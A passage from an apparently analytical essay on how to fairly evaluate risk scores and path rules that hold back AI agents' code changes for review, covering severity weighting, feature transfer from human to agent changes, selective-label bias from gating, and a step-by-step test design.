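| Path rule | 22 | 8 | 30% | 4,110 | 75% |

The path rule catches 18 fewer small harms than the score but 6 more large ones, so it is better whenever a large harm is more than three times as bad as a small one. A team whose worst mistakes destroy customer records should probably prefer the path rule, even though the score would do better in a standard comparison of capture rates.

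Nobody has shown that real path rules have this advantage, but Meta's comparison can't rule it out.

When harms are weighted by severity, a few large ones decide the result. With 10 large harms, catching one by luck changes the result by 500 hours, as much as 100 small harms. Luck also affects the recorded damage, which at PocketOS depended on the hosting provider's backups. It would therefore make sense to report small and large harms separately, and to have engineers who don't know the grades estimate how much damage each fault could plausibly have done.

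### From people's changes to agents' changes

A company could avoid the wait by using a score that already works on human changes, but some of the facts behind such scores mean something different when an agent wrote the change.

In Meta's change-level score, an author's earlier edits to the same files slightly lower the estimated risk. A developer who has edited a file 50 times probably remembers why it contains an odd-looking line. An agent's account may have edited the file 5,000 times, but a new session usually has only the information it reads or that someone has saved for it. If the agent works under a developer's name, the developer's earlier edits also lower the estimated risk of the agent's changes.

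The number of reviewers is a worse signal, because at Meta it partly reflects how much a change worries engineers. Many agents' changes merge with no outside reviewer, which would lower their estimated risk. A longer test plan also lowers the estimated risk, but an agent can write one in seconds.

AI-generated and human-written changes also differ in size. In Tran and colleagues' data, the median AI-generated change edited 89 lines and the median human-written one 33. A rule that held back every change above 122 lines would have held back a quarter of the human changes in the same data but a larger share of the AI-generated ones, whether or not those were more dangerous. Adams and colleagues found that people's changes at Meta are also getting longer, so even a score for human authors needs new data.

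Prime Video's paper *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* argues that its measurements still apply to AI-written code, because complexity and style violations describe the change whoever wrote it. The argument is partly reasonable, but the study doesn't test it. A program can measure how deeply loops are nested in anyone's code, but the same depth may go with a different chance of failure when an agent wrote the code.

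Agents may also fail at different kinds of work than people do. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for breaking changes, which stop existing users' code from working, in 7,191 agent and 1,402 human pull requests to Python projects. When generating code, agents introduced breaking changes less often than people did (3.45% against 7.40%). The agents' rate rose to 6.72% for refactoring and 9.35% for chores, the routine maintenance that many teams would grade as low risk.

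Facts about the file should transfer better to agent changes. The checkout code handles payments, and a dropped column is hard to restore, whether a person or an agent makes the change. This is a reason to use consequence classes, but it doesn't show that they predict incidents.

A study's findings may soon be out of date because companies replace their models within months. Tran and colleagues' single year of data mixes several generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents. Kraishan warns that results from mid-2025 may not hold for later agent versions. Reporting results separately for each model would help, but it would divide an already small number of incidents.

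### What gating does to the records

When a team acts on a score, it changes the data it could use to test that score. Of the 100 harmful changes, the first score caught 42 and the second caught 36, including 30 that both caught. If the company uses the first score to hold changes back, and reviewers find and remove the fault in half of the 42 changes it flagged, then 79 harmful changes remain. The first score flagged 21 of those. The second also flagged 21, made up of 15 that both scores caught and 6 that only the second caught. The incident records would therefore show a capture rate of 27% for both scores, even though the first caught more of the original 100.

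If reviewers remove two thirds of the faults, the first score appears to catch 14 of the remaining 72 and the second appears to catch 16. The first score is better, but it now looks worse because reviewers removed faults it had flagged.

In a related problem that statisticians call selective labels, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can learn whether a defendant held in jail would have failed to appear in court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a medical example, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients get the definitive diagnosis. A held code change is slightly different because it often still lands in a repaired form.

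Retraining can make this worse. If reviewers fix every dangerous migration, the migrations folder builds up a clean record. A score retrained on that record rates migrations as safe and stops holding them for review, so they cause incidents again.

Statistical corrections work only if every kind of change has some chance of going through without review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption fails when experts consistently make the same decision. A team that always reviews migrations has no record of what happens when they go unreviewed, and letting some through just to find out would be reckless.

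Some errors are filtered out even earlier, because agents fix them before committing, and studies of commit history don't capture these. *Between the Commits* (2026) used session transcripts from a codebase written entirely by AI and found errors in 15 of about 105 steps in which Claude generated code. Four were faults in the program's logic. No comparable figure exists for people.

### A fair test

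A fair test would compare all the methods on the same agent changes, in roughly this order:

1. Save the first version of every agent change, along with the model that wrote it and the consequence class of its files.
2. Have every method grade that version before anyone reviews it, and hide the grades from the reviewers.
3. Review the changes that any method would hold back, plus a random selection of those that all of them grade low.
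4. Record the faults that reviewers remove as well as the incidents that follow, for at least six months.
5. Have engineers who don't know the grades judge how much harm each removed fault would have done.
6. Compare the methods at equal gating rates, by number of harms and by severity, for each consequence class.

The methods can learn only from what the company knew at the time. *IRJIT* (2022) notes that ignoring the delay before a bug is found can give false estimates of performance. A path rule gates a fixed share of changes, so the other methods should be set to gate the same share, as they were in Meta's comparison.

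Recording the faults that reviewers remove prevents a score from looking worse just because they acted on it, but someone then has to judge whether each fault would really have caused an incident.

A random sample can reveal harmful changes that every method missed, but it has to be large. In the example with 100,000 changes, suppose reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 90,000 that one score let through. The sample would contain an average of only 1.3 of the 58 harmful changes, with a 27% chance of containing none. Each harmful change found would add 45 to the estimate of missed harms. Sampling more heavily from the dangerous classes of files would help. If 1,500 of the 90,000 changes touched those files and included 20 of the 58 harmful ones, reviewers could read all 1,500 and spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the others. The analysis would then have to weight the two groups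 to account for their different sampling rates.

Results for each class would still be rough. If 1,000 of the 100,000 changes were migrations and 1% of those were harmful, there would be only ten harmful migrations with which to compare the methods.

This design tests whether the grades predict harm. To learn whether using them prevents harm, a company would also have to give extra review to a random half of the high-grade changes and count incidents in both halves. Meta's experiments on choosing reviewers didn't do this. Prime Video's researchers plan a similar test, first running their classifier in shadow mode during live events, so that it grades changes without affecting them, and then measuring its effect in a randomised trial. Shadow mode is cheap enough for smaller companies too, and grades from before review are hard to reconstruct later if nobody saved them.
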